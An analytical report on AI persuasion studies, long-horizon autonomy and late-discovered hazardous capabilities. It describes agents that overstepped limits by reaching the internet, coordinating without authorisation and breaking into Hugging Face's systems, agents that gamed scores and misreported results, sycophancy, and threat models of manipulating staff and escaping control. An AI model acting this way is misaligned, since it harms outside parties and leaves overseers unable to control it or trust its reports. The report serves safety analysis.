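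Many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each listener. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other details. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a person who had none. The widely quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64.4% of the time" is the same result converted to a probability (1.81/2.81), and leaves out ties.

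The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with personal details than without them. Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding that a calculation error had produced a P value of 0.04 instead of 0.07. The much larger Science study found that personalisation added less than half a point on average. Personalisation may still help, but these experiments suggest it matters less than many people feared.

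In 2026, researchers tested AI against people who persuade for a living or for sport. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, and offered cash prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are relative to a neutral chat:

| Persuader | Effect in points |
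| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This advantage is narrow and may shrink in spoken conversation, where the AI would have to talk slowly enough for people to follow.

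AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at mobilising supporters. Signing a petition takes very little effort, so the result may not extend to harder or riskier actions.

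People may also resist AI less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which all participants talked to an AI system but some believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The example topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening.

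### More persuasive models made less accurate claims

The Science study also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. A search-enabled AI model did most of the checking, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
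| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the replies predicted to persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Telling a model to invent facts (Llama 3.1 405B) | No clear change | −2.5 points |

The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Under this instruction, the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every feature set for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Such a system made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. A listener would therefore hear about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and about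 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7.

People seem to be persuaded by the number of claims rather than by the false ones. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive, as the last row of the table shows. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to make more claims runs out of accurate ones.

Persuasion needs so little reliability mainly because listeners rarely notice false claims. A voter may never find out that a statistic was false, whereas a hacker quickly finds out that a password is wrong. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

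Persuasiveness tends to trade off against accuracy, but not always. Training on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and some of the 2026 models were more accurate than the human persuaders. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief.

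An accuracy rule should therefore make a model only slightly less persuasive when the facts support its argument, but much less persuasive when they do not. The rule works only if whoever runs the model keeps it in place, and someone who trains a small open model for propaganda has no reason to do so.

### Fading effects and scarce attention

Persuasion wears off. In the Science study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the election experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that fades in months could still decide an election if the conversations take place the week before.

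Persuaders face a harder problem outside these experiments, which paid people to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when nobody has to discuss politics. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, and a third group received no persuasion.

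Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, that would be a shift of about 1 percentage point (not statistically significant) from the hidden persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give it more openings. But that explains only some of the gap. Being in that group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have a persuasive conversation. If each of those conversations had worked as well as the open persuasion did, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), five times what Velez and colleagues found. A passing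 remark in a chat about something else evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument.

Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would be easier to catch. The test was also restrained because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade.

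Weaker evidence from real campaigns supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli found little sign of successful AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. If such a campaign texted a million people, and everyone who replied was as easy to persuade as the participants in the open conversation, it would gain about 3,600 supporters (1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.21), or 0.36% of the people it contacted. The real figure would probably be lower, because most people who replied did not stay in the conversation for long.

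Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated political advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. This is poor evidence about chatbots, since advertisements differ from conversations and many other things affect elections. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations found that none of the five it described reached much of an audience, but those operations used models from 2024 or earlier, and the report would not include an operation that nobody noticed.

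### Low cost and long relationships

Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful, but too small for most campaigns to transform an election. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce.

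The makers of popular chatbots, by contrast, do not have to pay for attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots each week. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. That is a small share of a very large number of conversations, and the users chose the subject themselves.

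Long relationships could also make people more receptive. In the stealth experiment, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks, before any persuasion began, but the persuasive effect did not clearly grow over the following eight weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) studied people who discussed the same topic with a model for four weeks. The interactions in both studies were unlike someone's relationship with a chatbot they have confided in for a year.

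Standard tests also cover only part of social influence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings ...*, Linch (2026) counts relationship-building, deception and inventing new ideologies as social influence too, and argues that people understand AI's abilities in this area much less well than its abilities in hacking or mathematics.

### Influence that nobody intended

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that models shifted people's opinions even without instructions to persuade.

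The best-known case of unintended influence began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. That May, the company acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because its other results looked good.

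OpenAI has admitted all of this. Whether GPT-4o caused serious harm is disputed. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide. Other families have made similar claims. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused the boy's death. He died two weeks before the April update, so the case concerns GPT-4o's behaviour more generally and is not evidence that the update was harmful.

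Sycophancy reverses the usual argument about reliability, because the model's unreliability is what makes it dangerous. A model that tells people they are right when they are wrong is dangerous to someone who is angry or unwell, even if it doesn't change their mind.

### Persuading the people in charge

Some researchers worry that an AI system could use persuasion against the company that built it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* argues that employees who work with a system every day could come to trust it and then agree to loosen its restrictions. The system would have less trouble getting their attention, because reading its output is part of their job.

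None of the experiments above tests this argument. Moving a stranger's opinion on taxes by 13 points is very different from getting a trained employee to break a security rule. The system would also need to be much more reliable than a political chatbot, since one employee who reported a suspicious conversation could expose the attempt. But it might need to persuade only one person.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

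Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious hazards. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked it alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. The company removed it from the framework in April 2025 and now deals with it through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The system card for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, therefore has no High or Critical rating for persuasion.

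Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess.

OpenAI's choice is easier to defend for political persuasion than for manipulation of a few important people, because the danger of political persuasion depends heavily on how many people a model reaches, which a capability test cannot measure. Neither approach would necessarily have caught the GPT-4o update, because a test of how well a model can change minds on request does not show whether it flatters people without being asked.

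## Is weak long-horizon autonomy a safety margin?

Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, hours or days without human help. An AI system without it should have trouble escaping human control and staying free. In October 2026, METR gave limited capability as its main reason for thinking Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. Yet three months earlier, OpenAI models that still failed at much ordinary work had broken into another company's systems by splitting the job among many agents. Weak autonomy provides a shrinking safety margin against lasting loss of control, and little protection against people who misuse AI.

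### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of long-horizon autonomy is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates where it has too few.
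2. The AI system attempts each task six times, with suitable tools.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, though people often mistake it for the time the system can keep working. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15 hours on the Zero Energy network, for example, was running time, not a time horizon. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as repairing a complicated program where each fix reveals a new fault.

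GPT-5, a model from August 2025, shows how to read a curve. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on LessWrong. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

The two published horizons imply that a is about 0.81, which gives these predictions:

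| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model with a horizon of about two hours can still complete some longer tasks. It also rises slowly towards certainty as they get shorter, and taken literally, it puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so that figure is only a rough indication of how far a model can be from dependable work.

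A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it fails.

### The latest figures and their uncertainty

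METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to separate the best models, and METR had only guessed how long people would take on many of the long ones. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

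METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

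The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record, and every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated these figures to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 131 days, even an error that large would shift the date at which AI systems reach a given horizon by only about five months.

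However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required little improvement in ability for this reason, but the leading models passed that range some time ago, so this does not explain their recent gains.

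### Why a software horizon may not carry over to other work

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary information, and software can check the results. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and results that are hard to score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it. METR also measures task length by how long the work takes people new to the project, who would be slower than an experienced employee. It found similar exponential growth in horizons in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If a model has a 12-hour horizon in software, its horizon in a field two orders of magnitude behind would be about seven minutes.

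Training helps explain the difference. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where software can check success quickly. Good choices of research direction are much harder to reward because they may take months to prove right. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

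Results from ordinary work are better but still mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In an earlier trial based on one Epoch researcher's job, AI had failed every task.

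For safety, it matters whether a hazardous activity is easy to check or messy. Much of hacking is easy to check, and METR's own tasks include cybersecurity. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore overstate how well a model would run an office but fairly indicate how well it would attack a network. Staying hidden for months among watchful people looks more like the messy work that models do badly.

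### Evidence that the margin exists

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Misaligned models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the case for the new rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They also thought that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

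The outside reviewers' case for low risk depends mostly on what the models can't do. If safeguards and training reduce the risk only a little, it could rise as soon as the models become more capable. The review was also fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had reached a similar judgment earlier in the year about the agents that AI companies use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without the company's permission or oversight. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of the report, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust. On that view,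 people were protected because the agents could not keep such a deployment going once the company tried to stop it.

Two tests of independent research show what the agents lack. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips but had no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen.

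GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though the model reported one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and neither properly disclosed this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data but also fell short of it. Their difficulty was therefore partly in implementing ideas, not only in coming up with them.

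The comparison was demanding because Epoch chose a method that had already worked, whereas many human research projects fail. A team of people starting from the same question might not have found that method either.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

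The agents failed mainly in judgment. They tested sensible hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the weak results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

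Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the results agree with Epoch's. In mid-2026, leading models could do days of technical work but could not reliably decide which work was worth doing.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Those weaknesses did not prevent the most serious known case of AI systems acting outside their developer's control. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, though it had failed Epoch's research test and never solved Zero Energy.

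OpenAI's account, together with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), gives this timeline:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop |
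| 4 July | The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing |
| 8 July | The agents regained contact with one another and access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face's systems and extended their access |
| 19 July | They gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |

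About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of about five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

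Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They had read a public description of the test and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the extra work did not improve their scores.

OpenAI says four behaviours contributed: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

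OpenAI also blamed gaps in its own precautions. It had not applied the protections of its public products to the test, and in a later experiment the standard ChatGPT setup made this kind of break-in more than 100 times less likely. It was also not running the system that monitors its models' reasoning, which it thinks would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for models of this level whenever they use tools in training or testing. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

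### Tests that reached real people

On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access in these tests.

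Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious.

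That search suggests such events are rare across all of a model's work. It is less reassuring about hacking tests with a live internet connection, since 9 runs in 43 is about one in five. In the four earlier cases, the models were also acting on false information about where they were. A system with better judgment might have noticed the mistake and stopped, so a lack of competence may have helped cause the harm.

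### Persistence without judgment

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for days on tasks that may have had no solution, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned their best ideas within ten hours and left most of their money unspent. Persistence is evidently not a single ability. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an agent can see at once whether a step in a hack has worked, but has little sense of whether its research is making progress.

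In both cases, the agents misjudged when to stop. The hacking agents kept going after they had cheated successfully, and the research agents handed in their papers even though they had failed. Epoch's models also worked hard to raise a score by means they recognised as worthless, and Claude Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In METR's study of the four companies, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary.

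This combination of skill and poor sense resembles the Golem Problem that Morris and colleagues described. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept going because they judged poorly what was worth doing, and their hacking skill made the results serious. Poor judgment did make systems stall in the research projects, and people who think gaps in competence keep uneven systems safe usually assume that it will.

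A few agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent told it to. A group of agents may therefore behave worse than most of its members would alone if the cautious ones only withdraw and the rest carry on.

### Who supplies the persistence

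When people misuse AI, a short time horizon mostly adds to the operator's workload. Suppose a criminal has a project that would take a skilled person 40 hours. On the curve for GPT-5, the model would have about a 9% chance of completing the project in one attempt and a 66% chance of completing a one-hour piece of it. If the criminal can divide the project into 40 one-hour pieces, check each one and repeat the failures, the model would need about 60 attempts in all.

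That calculation makes the criminal's task look easier than it would be, because it assumes that the project divides neatly, that failures have no consequences and that a model that fails once may succeed next time. GPT-5 failed at some tasks on every attempt, and the criminal would have to do those parts without it. But the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign worked in much the same way, using their own persistence and judgment to make up for what the model lacked.

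Loss of control differs from misuse because no human is helping the system. To stay outside its developer's control, a system would have to obtain computing power, avoid discovery and recover when people cut off its access, and it might have to do this for months. A single mistake could expose it, so the 50% horizon is far too lenient a measure. A 99% horizon would be closer to the reliability it needs, and on GPT-5's curve that was well under a minute. This is the best reason to think that weak autonomy still protects people from the worst outcomes.

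The protection depends on somebody noticing the mistakes and acting on them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident caused an outage, set off an alert and interfered with one another's work, yet their unauthorised activity lasted from May until July. Staff saw some of the signs but did not recognise what they meant. A company that relies on its models' mistakes to reveal unauthorised activity also needs people or software that will stop the models when that happens.

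The incident also fell well short of a catastrophe. The agents were mainly pursuing a test score, and OpenAI shut down the tests and isolated the model responsible. The incident therefore provides no evidence that the agents could have stayed free against people determined to stop them. It does show that a system can do real damage to outsiders long before it can resist that kind of opposition.

### How long the margin could last

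A time horizon describes one agent working alone. If agents can leave notes for each other, one can continue where another stopped, and the group may finish a job too long for any single agent. OpenAI concluded that sharing discoveries this way took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

A large group of agents can find a way past a barrier even when each agent is unlikely to. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. With a shared message board, all of them could then use the discovery. Large groups also help defenders, because if each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that at least one would do so is also about 70%. A large group is therefore both more capable and easier to detect. The outcome depends on how quickly people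 respond, and in June they saw an alert and let the test continue.

Individual horizons are growing too. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and the leading models' horizons have doubled every 131 days since, they would reach these lengths at about these times:

| 50% horizon on software tasks | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working week (40 hours) | Autumn 2026 | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
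| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Mid-2026 to late 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Late 2028 | Late 2027 to early 2029 |

These are extrapolations for checkable software work at a 50% success rate. Lasting loss of control would require reliable, unsupervised and secretive work, which should come later, though nobody has measured how much later. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in March that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

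Progress may also be speeding up because AI is helping with the research. METR investigated this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

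AI agents do poorly as independent researchers, but staff at AI companies probably make up for this as operators do in a cyberattack. These staff choose the questions, notice when a line of work has failed, and leave the engineering to the models. Weak autonomy therefore does not stop AI from speeding up the research that could make it more autonomous.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, since one measured increase in speed does not establish that each advance will bring the next one sooner. But the safety margin could disappear well before superintelligence, because a less capable AI system could still stay hidden from a company that is slow to respond. Cotra also helped investigate the Hugging Face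 incident, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she called it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

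## Are hazardous skills found before release?

In 2026, the leading AI companies found their models' most dangerous known skills, in hacking and code-breaking, before releasing the models to the public. But they cannot be sure of finding everything a model can do. Anthropic published a new code-breaking result from Claude Mythos Preview 16 weeks after announcing the model, and outsiders have repeatedly got much better results from existing models by using new prompts and tools. A late discovery matters most when anyone can download the model, because its developer can no longer withdraw it.

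### Why a skill can go unnoticed

A hazardous skill can go unnoticed before release because nobody has tested for it. For example, until the Virology Capabilities Test appeared in 2025, few people knew how models compared with virologists at solving laboratory problems.

A test can also end before a model shows a skill. The model might need a better prompt, more computation or a tool that does not exist yet, like the adapter that GPT-6 Astra later used on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Some behaviours appear only in long use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Although these were behaviours rather than skills, a 24-hour review is equally unlikely to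 reveal a skill that takes a model several days to demonstrate.

A skill can also be a by-product of training for something else. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, a stronger claim that is harder to check. A model that learns to write and repair programs will probably encounter many security flaws, even if no one means to teach it hacking.

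Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's unplanned hacking skill before release. The model solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on its first attempt, and the company decided not to make it generally available. Developers can find an unplanned skill much more easily in a field they already test.

### Gains without retraining

A short prompt can reveal a model's skills after its release. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems given to an OpenAI model that had been public for months. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model itself.

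Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed many such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They covered tools, prompting methods, software that organises a model's work, ways to choose among several answers, and ways to generate better data for further training. To compare them, they asked how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement:

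compute-equivalent gain = C₂ / C₁

C₁ is the compute used to train the improved model, and C₂ is the compute a model without the improvement would need to match it on the same task. Most of the improvements had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. Any extra training they required typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's compute threshold.

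These figures come from published results, and people are more likely to publish improvements that work. The gains also apply to particular tasks, so two improvements with a gain of 5 do not necessarily combine into a gain of 25.

Later work measured gains in hacking directly. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Palisade Research scored 95% on a set of high-school-level security puzzles by using ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%, but some of the increase came from newer models, so it does not isolate the effect of elicitation. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) measures that effect better. It reports improving an agent's score on the same puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score, using the equivalent of eight hours on a single high-end chip.

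Leading models can now use far more computation than that. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one code-breaking project. After the researchers sent a last message encouraging Mythos Preview to look for findings that were hard to make, the model used a billion output tokens over three days to refine its attack into the one they published. That many tokens would cost an outside customer about $125,000 at the price given in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, $125 per million output tokens. A billion tokens is also ten times the 100 million that government testers allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones in July. A developer that tests many skills on a normal budget could easily miss one like this.

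### Discoveries after a model appears

Of the results published that summer, an attack on HAWK came closest to a late discovery. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Mythos Preview found the attack, which significantly weakens HAWK, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

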